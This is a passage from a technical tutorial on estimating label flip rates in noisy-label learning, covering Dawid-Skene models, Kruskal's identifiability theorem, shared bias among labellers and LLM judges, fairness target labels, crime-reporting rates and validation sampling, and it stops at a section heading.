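Suppose three labellers each judge the same 10,000 patients. Labeller 1 records a 1 for 2,200 of them, labeller 2 for 3,000 and labeller 3 for 2,600. Labellers 1 and 2 both record a 1 for 1,140 patients, labellers 1 and 3 for 1,340, labellers 2 and 3 for 1,420, and all three for 898.

If labellers 1 and 2 had nothing in common, they would both record a 1 for 0.22 × 0.30, or 6.6%, of the patients. They actually do so for 11.4%. The excess, C₁₂, is 0.048, and the same calculation gives C₁₃ = 0.0768 and C₂₃ = 0.064. When errors are independent given the true label, the labellers agree more than chance predicts only because they are judging the same true label. Writing d for a labeller's gap b − a, this means

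C₁₂ = π(1 − π)·d₁·d₂

and likewise for the other pairs. Combining the three pairs isolates one labeller:

C₁₂·C₁₃/C₂₃ = π(1 − π)·d₁² = 0.0576

This still does not separate the prevalence from the labeller's accuracy. The seventh number, the share of patients with three 1s, does. Let q₁ be the share of 1s from labeller 1, q₁₂ the share of patients with a 1 from both 1 and 2, and so on. Then

T = q₁₂₃ − q₁q₂₃ − q₂q₁₃ − q₃q₁₂ + 2q₁q₂q₃ = 0.02304

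Under the model, T equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)·d₁d₂d₃. Dividing it by the square root of C₁₂C₁₃C₂₃, which is 0.01536, cancels the gaps:

(1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) = 1.5

The solution is π = 0.2, so d₁² = 0.0576/0.16 = 0.36 and d₁ = 0.6. Labeller 1's share of 1s is a₁ + π·d₁ = 0.22, which gives a₁ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.7. The same steps give a₂ = 0.2 and b₂ = 0.7 for labeller 2, and a₃ = 0.1 and b₃ = 0.9 for labeller 3. The calculation uses no true labels, but it assumes that a < b for one of the labellers, which rules out the mirror solution.

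With real data, one usually fits the model by expectation–maximisation, which also gives each item's probability of being positive. A patient with 1s from labellers 1 and 2 and a 0 from labeller 3 has a probability of 0.0098/(0.0098 + 0.0144), or 40%, although a majority vote would call this patient positive. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which independent labellers missed positives more often than they raised false alarms. With three labels per item, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.881 and majority vote scored 0.794.

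Only some items need three labels. Once we have estimated the labellers' flip rates from those items, we can apply the corrections for known rates to items that only one of these labellers has labelled.

### Two labellers and a classifier's score

Hui and Walter's design needs two populations with different prevalence, and each labeller must have the same flip rates in both. Hanada and Futami create the populations by splitting the items at a threshold on a classifier's score. The scores need not be accurate probabilities, as long as positives are more common in one group than in the other.

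Suppose labellers 1 and 2 judge the four-cell population from the earlier examples. The classifier puts the first two cells, with a prevalence of 20%, in the low-score group and the other two, with a prevalence of 75%, in the high-score group. The flip rates then follow in three steps:

1. Between the low and the high group, labeller 1's share of 1s rises from 22% to 55%, and labeller 2's from 30% to 57.5%. Each rise is the labeller's gap times the same difference in prevalence, so d₂/d₁ = 27.5/33 = 0.833.
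2. Within the groups, the excess agreement C₁₂ is 0.048 and 0.05625. Dividing by 0.833 leaves π(1 − π)·d₁², which is 0.0576 in the low group and 0.0675 in the high group.
3. That quantity also equals (q₁ − a₁)(b₁ − q₁). So (0.22 − a₁)(b₁ − 0.22) = 0.0576 and (0.55 − a₁)(b₁ − 0.55) = 0.0675. The only solution with a₁ < b₁ is a₁ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.7.

If the two groups have nearly the same prevalence, both rises in the first step are close to zero and their ratio is mostly sampling error. The design also uses all its equations to estimate the unknowns, leaving none to test its assumptions. With only one labeller, the groups would not help, because the whole rectangle of solutions would remain.

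Hanada and Futami tested the two-group method on 12,000 simulated items, using a third of them to estimate the flip rates, a third to recalibrate a classifier and a third to test it. Recalibrating the classifier on the two annotators' raw labels with a standard two-parameter method reduced its calibration error only from 11.4 to 9.3 percentage points. Using the estimated flip rates reduced the error to 1.0 point, close to the 0.6 points achieved with true labels.

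They also simulated annotators for four real tabular data sets. The two-group method estimated the flip rates with a root-mean-square error of 2.6 percentage points. A version that divides the scores into ten intervals reduced this to 1.7, about the same as using three annotators without scores, so here the classifier's scores helped about as much as a third annotator. Using three annotators with scores gave 1.2. In all these simulations the annotators' errors were independent by design.

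A further test used three human labels for each photograph, reduced to animal or vehicle. Recalibration with flip rates estimated from these labels alone lowered the error against the reference labels from 2.1 to 0.5 points, while recalibration on the average of the raw labels raised it to 4.4. The labelling errors were not guaranteed to be independent, but it is seldom unclear whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle, and people are unlikely to share a prejudice about it.

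### Kruskal's condition and the three-label theorem

In 1977 Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem about three labels that covers any number of classes, and Sidiropoulos and Bro extended it to any number of labels in 2000. Each label has a table with one row for each true class, listing the probabilities of the recorded values. The Kruskal rank of the table is the largest number r such that, in every set of r rows, no row is a weighted combination of the others. If there are K classes and p labels that are independent given the class, all the tables and the prevalences are identifiable, up to renaming the classes, when

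sum of the p ranks ≥ 2K + p − 1

With two classes, a label's rank is 2 if the label is informative (a ≠ b) and 1 if it is not. The condition then means that at least three labels must be informative, and adding uninformative ones does not affect whether it holds.

Liu and colleagues use this to prove that three independent, informative labels per item are necessary and sufficient to identify the flip rates at a single input x. They assume that all three labels have the same flip rates, so the only unknowns are a, b and η(x), and only the number of 1s among an item's labels matters. Two labels give two equations, one for the share of items with one 1 and one for the share with two 1s, while three labels give three equations.

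"At a single input" means that the flip rates can vary with x in any way. The theorem therefore requires three labels, whereas Hui and Walter need only two because they assume that each label's flip rates are the same in both populations. Working at a single input also requires knowing how often each pattern of labels occurs among items with exactly those features, and both classes must occur among those items. If every item at x is positive, the labels determine b but not a.

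### Neighbours and features in place of labellers

Most data sets have only one label per item. Liu and colleagues explain that some methods for such data work by finding substitutes for the other two labels.

If an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same flip rates, their three recorded labels can substitute for three labels of one item. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which more than 99% of items shared their true label with both neighbours when the features came from a network trained on correct labels, and around 80% did when the network was trained on noisy labels.

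The assumption that neighbours share a true label fails where classes overlap. In the four-cell population, three people from the third cell all have the same true label only 28% of the time. Treating three people from the same cell as three labels for one person would give flip rates of a = 0.22 and b = 0.58 instead of 0.1 and 0.7. This pair lies outside the rectangle of solutions, so it does not fit the labels. Like anchor points, neighbours work well only if the features leave little doubt about the class.

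Features can also replace labellers, because Kruskal's theorem applies to any observed variable with a limited number of values. For example, a symptom that occurs in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones could replace labeller 3 in the worked example. Liu and colleagues prove that, for K classes, one informative label and K informative features are enough if they are all independent given the class. With two classes, that is again three variables.

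They tested whether features closer to this ideal improve estimates of the flip rates on CIFAR-10. When 30% of labels flipped asymmetrically between classes, features learned from the noisy labels gave an average error of 14.5 percentage points per entry in the table of flip rates, compared with about 6 if all labels were assumed correct. Features learned without labels reduced the error to 4.4, and features designed to be fully separated from each other reduced it to 3.7. The estimator in this experiment relies on near neighbours, so the better features may have helped by bringing items of the same class closer together rather than by being independent.

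A third possibility is to use other labels on the same item. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, study images that can carry many tags. To find the flip rates of the tag "sea", one could use the tags "blue" and "dolphin", if these are independent given whether the sea is in the picture. The paper proves that one additional tag is not enough, and that two are enough if they are independent in this way but not if they are dependent.

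Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026), in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*, use independent features differently. They start from several unlabelled samples that mix the same classes in different, unknown proportions. The recorded 1s and the recorded 0s are two such samples. Subtracting a share of the recorded 0s from the recorded 1s removes negatives, and the difficulty in the earlier sections was knowing when to stop. If two features are independent within each class, their covariance in a mixture with a share w of positives is

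w(1 − w) × (difference between the class means of feature 1) × (difference for feature 2)

This is zero only for a pure class, so one can stop when the two features become unrelated. No input has to be positive or negative with certainty.

Their theorem covers any number of classes. Each class needs only one pair of features that are independent within it, along with conditions that exclude coincidental solutions. With two classes, the main condition is that each feature's distribution differs between them. Kanamori and colleagues point out that, unlike irreducibility, independence can be checked on held-out data, because the candidate for a pure class is a combination of observed samples. In their experiments on blood cell measurements, the method recovered several classes better than clustering or pairwise estimates of mixture proportions.

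### When all labellers share a prejudice

Suppose 10,000 patients include 1,000 depressed women and 1,000 depressed men, and every doctor mistakes depression in men for overwork. Each doctor diagnoses depression in 90% of the depressed women and in 5% of everyone else, including the depressed men. Apart from this shared mistake, the doctors' errors are independent.

Three doctors' diagnoses then fit Dawid and Skene's model perfectly, but the hidden class it recovers is "depressed woman". The method estimates a prevalence of 10%, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.9 for every doctor. The true prevalence is 20%, and the true b is 0.475. A classifier trained with these estimates would predict that men are never depressed. Analysing men separately does not help, because the doctors' diagnoses of men agree no more often than they would by chance. This would happen whether no men were depressed or doctors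 could not recognise depression in men.

If we add a fourth doctor without the prejudice, who diagnoses 90% of all depressed patients and 5% of the others, the fit is still perfect, even though there are now 15 equations for 9 unknowns. But the most accurate doctor now appears to be the least accurate, because the method counts this doctor's correct diagnoses of men as false alarms and estimates a false-positive rate of 14.4%, compared with 5% for the prejudiced doctors. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a related problem in data on unsafe content, where the model treats legitimate minority opinions as incompetence.

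*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proves a general version of this for pairs of claims of which exactly one is true. If two judges consistently accept the same claim from each pair, swapping "true" and "false" turns their shared correct answers into shared errors without changing anything observable. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) therefore drops the independence assumption for labels from language models and derives only bounds. *JABER* (2026) models shared bias alongside the correctness of each label. In the depression example, however, there would be no leftover correlation for such a model to explain.

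### How correlated errors are in practice

Weaker dependence also distorts the estimates. In the worked example with three labellers, suppose the errors of labellers 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.1 among negatives and 0.06 among positives. They then both record a 1 for 1,260 patients instead of 1,140. The formulas attribute the extra agreement to the true label, so the estimates of b₁ and b₂ rise from 0.70 to 0.72. The estimate for labeller 3, whose errors are independent, falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

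Measured correlations between language models are much larger. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey sampling, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth

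k/(1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent ones, which comes to 2.2 for this panel. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Dawid and Skene's method did not fix this. On Kohli's main data set, it was 70.7% accurate, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote and a predicted 94% for independent judges with the same error rates. On another data set, it did slightly better than majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%.

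Items that are hard for everyone also break the independence assumption, even if no labeller is prejudiced. Kohli grouped items by difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about them, and found that it explained only 7% of the shortfall. Choosing more varied models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs were all from different developers.

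Kohli estimates that a panel of people is equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as a panel of models. This probably overstates people's advantage. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels per item from a pool of 100, which removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The correct answer was also the majority view of those 100 people, so a prejudice shared by most of them would count as correct.

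Gorbett and colleagues instead measured shared errors by checking the answers of 15 models with downloadable weights against known facts. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with the 9.3% expected if each model had the same error rate but erred independently. On film reviews, Dawid and Skene's model underestimated the measured rate of shared error for most pairs.

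They also found a way to detect some shared errors without true labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the data set. In the remaining shared errors, at least one of the models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer without labels.

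## Setting the flip rates from outside knowledge

When the labels can't determine the flip rates, someone who knows how the labels came about may be able to supply them. The target-label model of Kehrenberg and colleagues, in which each of two groups has its own pair of rates, relies on such knowledge. If f(x) is the probability of the label a person would have without the bias, which they call the target label, the probability of a recorded 1 is

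a₁ + (b₁ − a₁)·f(x) in group 1 and a₂ + (b₂ − a₂)·f(x) in group 2

The user sets these four rates before training, which then works like forward correction.

### From a target rate to flip rates

Kehrenberg and colleagues start from a target rate π, the share of a group that would get a 1 without the bias. Let ρ be the share that gets a recorded 1. With y as the target label, Bayes' rule gives

b = P(y = 1 | ỹ = 1)·ρ/π and 1 − a = P(y = 0 | ỹ = 0)·(1 − ρ)/(1 − π)

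The labels give the recorded rate ρ and the user chooses the target rate π, but many pairs of flip rates a and b meet the same target. In *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels*, Kehrenberg, Chen and Quadrianto (2020) have two equations and four free variables for the two groups. They choose the solution that changes the fewest labels, which treats every recorded 1 as correct if the target is above the recorded rate and every recorded 0 as correct if it is below.

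The main example is Adult, a set of US census records in which the label is 1 if a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The records are divided by race, and the recorded rate of 1s is 0.156 in group 1 and 0.267 in group 2. The target rate for both groups is the average, 0.211. In group 1 every recorded 1 is correct, so a₁ = 0 and b₁ = 0.156/0.211 = 0.74. In group 2 every recorded 0 is correct, so b₂ = 1 and a₂ = 1 − 0.733/0.789 = 0.07.

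Other targets give quite different accounts of the bias:

| Target rate for both groups | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (the lower recorded rate) | 0 | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.211 (the average) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 0.267 (the higher recorded rate) | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 1 |

All the errors in the first row are undeserved 1s in group 2, and all those in the last row are missed 1s in group 1. Even with the target fixed at 0.211, a₁ = 0.05 and b₁ = 0.55 would meet it just as well as the pair in the table.

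The Adult labels record what people earned, and nobody suggests that the census missed a quarter of the high earners in group 1. The value b₁ = 0.74 describes a hypothetical world in which both groups have high incomes equally often. The target is therefore a value judgement about how the classifier should treat the groups, and checking the records could not prove it wrong. The 2020 paper accepts this, noting that the target distribution "does not have meaning on its own". By contrast, the share of diabetics without a diagnosis is a fact that blood tests can establish.

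### Accuracy against the biased labels

In *Tuning Fairness by Marginalizing Latent Target Labels*, Kehrenberg and colleagues report results on the Adult dataset, with groups defined by race, for logistic regression (LR) and a more flexible classifier, a Gaussian process (GP). The ratio in the table is group 1's rate of positive predictions divided by group 2's, so 1 means equal rates.

| Trained to predict | Race as a feature | LR ratio | LR accuracy | GP ratio | GP accuracy |
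|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | No | 0.57 | 84.6% | 0.56 | 85.3% |
| Recorded label | Yes | 0.74 | 84.6% | 0.50 | 85.4% |
| Target label | No | 0.73 | 84.4% | 0.62 | 85.3% |
| Target label | Yes | 1.03 | 84.3% | 0.89 | 85.0% |

The target labels bring the groups' rates closer together with almost no loss of accuracy. But accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. Under the model, those labels are wrong for about 5.5% of people, so a classifier that predicted every target label correctly would score only 94.5%. The figures therefore can't confirm the flip rates, and choosing the rates by accuracy would favour assuming no bias.

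Kehrenberg and colleagues make a similar point in the 2020 version, where they drop people from the test set until each recorded label has equal numbers from both groups. On this test set, target labels raised the ratio for logistic regression from 0.83 to 0.90 by race and from 0.52 to 0.93 by gender, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Dropping people equalises the recorded rates but doesn't correct the remaining labels.

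### What a second group adds

Unless race is a feature, both groups share one classifier. This is a substantive assumption, because it means that people with the same features have the same chance of a true 1 whatever their group. If it holds, we can compare the groups at the same x. Eliminating η(x) from their two observation equations gives a straight line,

q₂(x) = h + k·q₁(x), where k = (b₂ − a₂)/(b₁ − a₁) and h = a₂ − k·a₁

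The labels determine h and k if q₁ takes at least two values. The same line converts one group's flip rates into the other's: a₂ = h + k·a₁ and b₂ = h + k·b₁. These two equations relate four rates, so two rates remain free.

Outside knowledge can supply those two. Suppose we know that group 1 has no false positives and group 2 has no missed positives, the same pattern of zeros as in the Adult example. Then a₂ = h and b₁ = (1 − h)/k, and no cell has to be certain to be positive or negative. Take the four cells with probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with b₁ = 0.7 and a₂ = 0.1. The recorded rates are 0.07, 0.21, 0.42 and 0.63 in group 1, and 0.19, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.91 in group 2. The line through these points has h = 0.1 and k = 1.286, so the formulas return a₂ = 0.1 and b₁ = 0.7.

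One of the two known zeros must be a false-positive rate and the other a false-negative rate. If neither group has false positives, then h = 0, and we learn only the ratio of b₂ to b₁. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021) show in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* that this ratio is still useful. Their method, PURPLE, estimates how much more common a condition is in one group than in another, even when neither prevalence is identifiable.

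For example, suppose group 1 has 100 people in each cell and group 2 has 200, 100, 50 and 50. The true prevalences are 47.5% and 31.3%. If doctors diagnose 30% of the cases in group 1 and 60% in group 2, the recorded rates are 14.3% and 18.8%, so the condition looks less common in group 1. But within every cell, the recorded rate in group 2 is twice that in group 1, so b₂/b₁ = 2. Multiplying the recorded ratio of 0.76 by 2 gives 1.52, the true relative prevalence.

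All this fails if the true label depends on the group even among people with the same features. The eight recorded rates in the earlier example would also arise if every label were correct and people in group 1 really were positive less often. So we can't use the comparison to tell label bias from a real difference between the groups, which is often the question in dispute.

Shanmugam and Pierson suggest two checks. A model that lets the effect of symptoms vary freely by group should not predict diagnoses better than PURPLE, and PURPLE's predicted diagnosis rates should match the recorded ones in each group. Failing either check is evidence against the assumptions, but passing both doesn't confirm them, because PURPLE also passes when one group's true risk is a constant multiple of the other's. In that case it attributes the difference to diagnosis. Shanmugam and Pierson also find that the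 estimate is a lower bound on the disparity if the same symptoms indicate a higher risk in the group where the condition is more common.

### Values that the labels can refute

Since q always lies between a and b, the labels rule out any claimed value of a above the lowest q and any claimed value of b below the highest q. This test can be applied to each group separately. In a finite sample the extremes of q are uncertain, so a small violation may be due to chance.

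The Adult setting b₁ = 0.74 would probably fail the test. The features include capital gains, and nearly everyone with very large gains has a high income. If more than 74% of such people in group 1 have a recorded label of 1, the setting can't describe how the labels arose, although it may still equalise the predictions as intended.

Every pair of flip rates in the solution set passes the test, even if the rates are wrong. The table shows what happens when a user supplies different rates for the original four-cell population, where q is 0.16, 0.28, 0.46 and 0.64.

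| Supplied a, b | η′, cells 1 to 4 | Prevalence | Refuted by the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.70 (true) | 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.475 | No |
| 0.05, 0.70 | 0.17, 0.35, 0.63, 0.91 | 0.52 | No |
| 0.10, 0.80 | 0.09, 0.26, 0.51, 0.77 | 0.41 | No |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 0.08, 0.23, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.36 | No |
| 0.10, 0.60 | 0.12, 0.36, 0.72, 1.08 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 0.20, 0.70 | −0.08, 0.16, 0.52, 0.88 | 0.37 | Yes |

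Classification tolerates moderate errors in a and b. The third cell stays above 0.5 as long as the supplied values add up to less than 0.92, and their true sum is 0.80. Estimated prevalence is more sensitive. Near the true values, overestimating b by one percentage point lowers the estimate by 0.8 points, and overestimating a by one point lowers it by 0.9. In general, an error in a changes the estimate by (1 − π)/(b − a) times the size of the error. If only 2% of people were positive, with the same flip rates, a one-point error in a would change the estimate by 1.6 points, which is most of the 2%.

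If the supplied flip rates differ wrongly between two groups, the predictions will differ too. Suppose two groups have identical recorded rates but the user supplies b = 0.7 for one and 0.9 for the other. The classifier will then accept the third cell in the first group only. Ignoring a real difference in flip rates is also harmful. According to *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020), earlier methods for fair classification with noisy labels assumed the same noise rates in every group. In experiments, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) changed some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative. This had a large effect on the share of that group's positives that the classifier found, and it harmed fairness more than removing members of the group from the data did. Even when the label bias was weak, leaving the group out of training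 gave better results than including it.

### Where the rates come from

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on fairness often acknowledge label bias but rarely measure it. Medicine has the best supply of measurements. The manual for a diagnostic test usually gives its sensitivity, which is b, and its specificity, which is 1 − a. These figures apply only if the test alone decides the label and the patients resemble those in the manual's studies. Shanmugam and Pierson note that this information is often missing for underreported conditions. They cite an estimate that doctors identify only about 25% of true cases of intimate partner violence, and that this share differs between racial groups.

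Audits of past decisions are another source, but many check only the recorded 1s. These audits measure the share of recorded 1s that are wrong, which is not a flip rate, and they don't measure missed positives.

Crime surveys ask people whether they have been victims and whether they told the police. *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the Bureau of Justice Statistics' report on the US National Crime Victimization Survey, gives the share of incidents that somebody reported to the police as 73% for robbery, 69% for aggravated assault, 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. If the label is a police report, these shares are values of b, and a single b for all violent crime would fit none of these crimes well.

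The figures also depend on the survey. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (2025) puts violent victimisations at 23.3 per 1,000 people, of which 11.2 were reported to the police, so b is 0.48. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 28.7 per 1,000 for the same year, using a redesigned questionnaire, and warns against comparing the two. Dividing the same 11.2 by 28.7 would lower b to 0.39. Sampling error also affects the figures. The share of serious violence reported to the police rose from about half to over 60% in 2024, and the Substack post *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, by jasher, attributes the rise mostly to a smaller sample.

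Tools that predict reoffending usually learn from arrests, which adds a second step after reporting. If victims report 73% of robberies and the police make an arrest in, say, 30% of those, then b is 0.22 per robbery. But the label describes a person over a period of time. Someone who commits three robberies, each with an independent 22% chance of arrest, has about a 52% chance of being arrested at least once. So b is higher for frequent offenders, and the rate per robbery understates the rate per person.

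*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how often violent crimes in police records from 16 US states led to an arrest. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. For assault and robbery, they were generally higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, largely because police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made fewer arrests per crime. The true rates are probably lower than those measured, since the records omit crimes that nobody reported. The paper concludes that these records alone are not enough to correct the bias in arrest labels.

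### Ranges instead of single values

Someone who can't defend a single value may be able to defend a range. Suppose outside evidence for the four-cell population puts a between 0.08 and 0.12 and b between 0.65 and 0.75. As before, the extremes are at two corners:

- With a = 0.12 and b = 0.75, the prevalence is 0.42 and the third cell's probability is 0.54.
- With a = 0.08 and b = 0.65, the prevalence is 0.54 and the third cell's probability is 0.67.

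The labels alone were consistent with any prevalence from 0.27 to 0.60 and didn't determine how to classify the third cell. The outside ranges determine that classification but not the flip rates.

This is a simple sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a conclusion depends on an assumption that the data can't test. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, apply this to tools that predict reoffending. They assume a value for the number of people who reoffended without being arrested, but make no assumption about which reoffenders escape arrest.

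Suppose we test a tool on 100 people. It flags 20 of the 40 whom the police rearrest and 15 of the other 60, so it appears to miss 50% of reoffenders and wrongly flag 25% of the rest. Now suppose 10 of those 60 are hidden reoffenders. If the tool flagged all ten, its true miss rate is 40% and its true false-positive rate is 10%. If it flagged none of them, the rates are 60% and 30%. A constant b would remove this uncertainty, because the tool would flag hidden reoffenders as often as rearrested ones. The miss rate would stay at 50% and the false-positive rate would be 20%.

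Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed data on COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that ProPublica journalists had accused of bias against Black defendants. For simplicity, they assume that only white defendants include hidden reoffenders. The tool's observed AUC for white defendants was about 0.69. If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% were, which would make the groups' true reoffending rates equal, it could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

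COMPAS also appeared well calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested about equally often. It would fail a standard calibration test if just 20 defendants, all with a score of 8, had reoffended without being rearrested. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a similar score seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. That result could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. These are worst-case or best-case patterns, but the observed data cannot rule them out.

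Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automate such calculations. The user draws a causal graph of the suspected bias and limits the size of the bias, and an optimiser finds the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the data. They judged that 69% of the benchmark data sets they examined had labels that were biased substitutes for the outcome of interest. Realistic amounts of bias often made the ranges too wide to be useful. Demographic parity, which compares the groups' rates of positive predictions, was the least sensitive to bias, while predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct, was the most sensitive.

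Demographic parity can be calculated without any labels, which is an advantage here. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) also finds that demographic parity and equality of opportunity are robust as training constraints when the disadvantaged group's labels are biased. Equality of opportunity requires a classifier to find the same share of actual positives in each group. Robustness to label bias doesn't make a measure the right one, though, and demographic parity ignores whether predictions are correct.

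### Why a prior never washes out

A Bayesian prior gives each combination of flip rates and classifier a probability before we see any labels. In most problems the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but here some of that influence is permanent because the likelihood depends on the flip rates and the classifier only through q.

Suppose an analyst considers only two accounts of the four-cell population. In the first, all the labels are correct, and in the second, a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, with the matching classifier. The analyst thinks the second is three times as likely as the first. Any given set of labels has the same probability under both accounts, so the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a billion labels. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) gives the general rule that, for fixed values of the identifiable quantities, the data don't change the distribution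 of everything else.

The labels still rule out some values of *a*. If the prior on *a* is uniform between 0 and 0.5, the posterior will end with all its probability at or below 0.16. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) describes how the data locate a region and the prior determines the probabilities within it. *On Bayesian Oracle Properties* (2015) cites an example in which the posterior stays uniform over an interval that never shrinks.

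A prior that is flat over a′, b′ and the probability η′ in each cell can strongly favour one solution, even though it looks neutral. Because η′ = (q − a′)/(b′ − a′), a small range of q corresponds to a range of η′ that is 1/(b′ − a′) times as wide. With four cells, the posterior density of the flip rates is therefore proportional to 1/(b′ − a′)⁴ inside the rectangle of solutions. The density is 19 times as high at a′ = 0.16 and b′ = 0.64 as at a′ = 0 and b′ = 1. With 40 cells and the same extremes of q, the factor would be over five trillion, and nearly all the posterior probability would lie near the maximal-denoising corner.

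The flat prior does this because it makes some near-certain cells almost inevitable. If 40 probabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, a few will probably lie close to each end. The prior therefore works much like an assumption of anchor points, even if the analyst did not intend one. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows more generally that a prior can identify a parameter in the Bayesian sense when the data alone do not.

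An analyst can avoid this by estimating the whole set of solutions. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) proves, for a broad class of models, that the posterior for the set converges to the true set. In the four-cell example, the result would be a prevalence range of 0.27 to 0.60. If a posterior concentrates on a much narrower range, the extra precision comes from its prior.

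## Estimating the flip rates from a small clean sample

Checking the true labels of some items turns the flip rates from assumptions into measurements. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw items at random from the population that supplied the biased labels.
2. Establish each item's true label by a better method, such as a diagnostic interview or a blood test.
3. Estimate b as the share of true positives with a recorded 1, and a as the share of true negatives with a recorded 1.
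4. Fix these rates.
5. Train the classifier on the large biased set with forward correction, or train it to predict the recorded label and rescale its output.

In the four-cell population with a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, checking 400 people would find about 190 positives, 133 of them with a recorded 1, and 210 negatives, 21 of them with a recorded 1. The estimates are b = 133/190 = 0.7 and a = 21/210 = 0.1. This method doesn't require any cell to be certain or the classifier to take a particular form.

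### Which items to check

Many audits check only the recorded 1s, so they don't count the missed positives. Among those 400 people, 133 of the 154 recorded 1s (86%) are correct. Combined with the limits that the biased labels set on the flip rates, this share is compatible with any prevalence from 33% to 52%.

Comparing the cells can recover the flip rates if they are constant across cells. Per 100 people, the cells contain 7, 21, 42 and 63 correct 1s, and 9, 7, 4 and 1 wrong 1s. These pairs lie on a straight line, which extends to 10 wrong 1s where nobody is positive and 70 correct 1s where everybody is. These values give the true flip rates. Checking some recorded 0s is safer, though, because the comparison relies on extrapolation and is impossible when a = 0, which leaves no wrong 1s to compare.

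Correcting every wrong 1 and leaving the 0s alone produces positive-unlabelled data. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025), which studies enrolment in Ghana's national health insurance, also shows how partial checking turns two-sided errors into one-sided ones.

Drawing fixed numbers of recorded 1s and 0s also works, but the calculation has to weight each group by its share of the population. Checking 50 of each would find about 43 positives among the 1s and 12 among the 0s. Without weights, these counts give b = 0.79 and a = 0.15. Weighting the 1s by 38.5% and the 0s by 61.5% recovers the true values, b = 0.7 and a = 0.1. *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021) compares designs of this kind, including one that uses error rates estimated from the first half of the sample to choose the second half.

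Choosing which items to check by their features does not bias the estimates of a or b if the errors depend only on the true label, but choosing items because the record looks suspicious does. If nobody controlled which items were checked, one needs a model of how likely each item was to be checked. *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* (2025) tests this approach on simulated health records.

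### How many checks

With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives in the clean sample, the standard errors of b and a are √(b(1 − b)/n₁) and √(a(1 − a)/n₀). For 100 random checks in the four-cell population, these are 0.067 and 0.041, respectively.

These errors carry over to the corrected prevalence, (ρ − a)/(b − a), where ρ is the share of recorded 1s. As with rates set from outside knowledge, an error in b counts about 0.8 times and an error in a about 0.9 times. Together they give a standard error of √(0.053² + 0.036²) = 0.064, assuming that the biased set is large enough to determine ρ exactly. The general formula for the variance is

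[π·b(1 − b) + (1 − π)·a(1 − a)] / [n·(b − a)²]

so halving the gap between a and b roughly quadruples the number of checks needed.

Rare positives also increase the number of checks needed. Estimating b with a standard error of 0.05 takes 84 positives, which means checking about 180 people at random if 47.5% of people are positive, and 4,200 if 2% are.

Separate rates are necessary whenever the errors may depend on a feature the classifier uses. If doctors all overlook depression in men, a clean sample can reveal this where repeated biased labels cannot, but only if b is calculated separately for men and women. Distinguishing b = 0.7 in one group from b = 0.6 in another by two standard errors takes about 180 checked positives in each group. For rates that vary with many features, one can fit a logistic regression that predicts the recorded label among the checked positives, and another among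 the checked negatives, but the sample then has to grow with the number of coefficients.

### Estimating prevalence from the same checks

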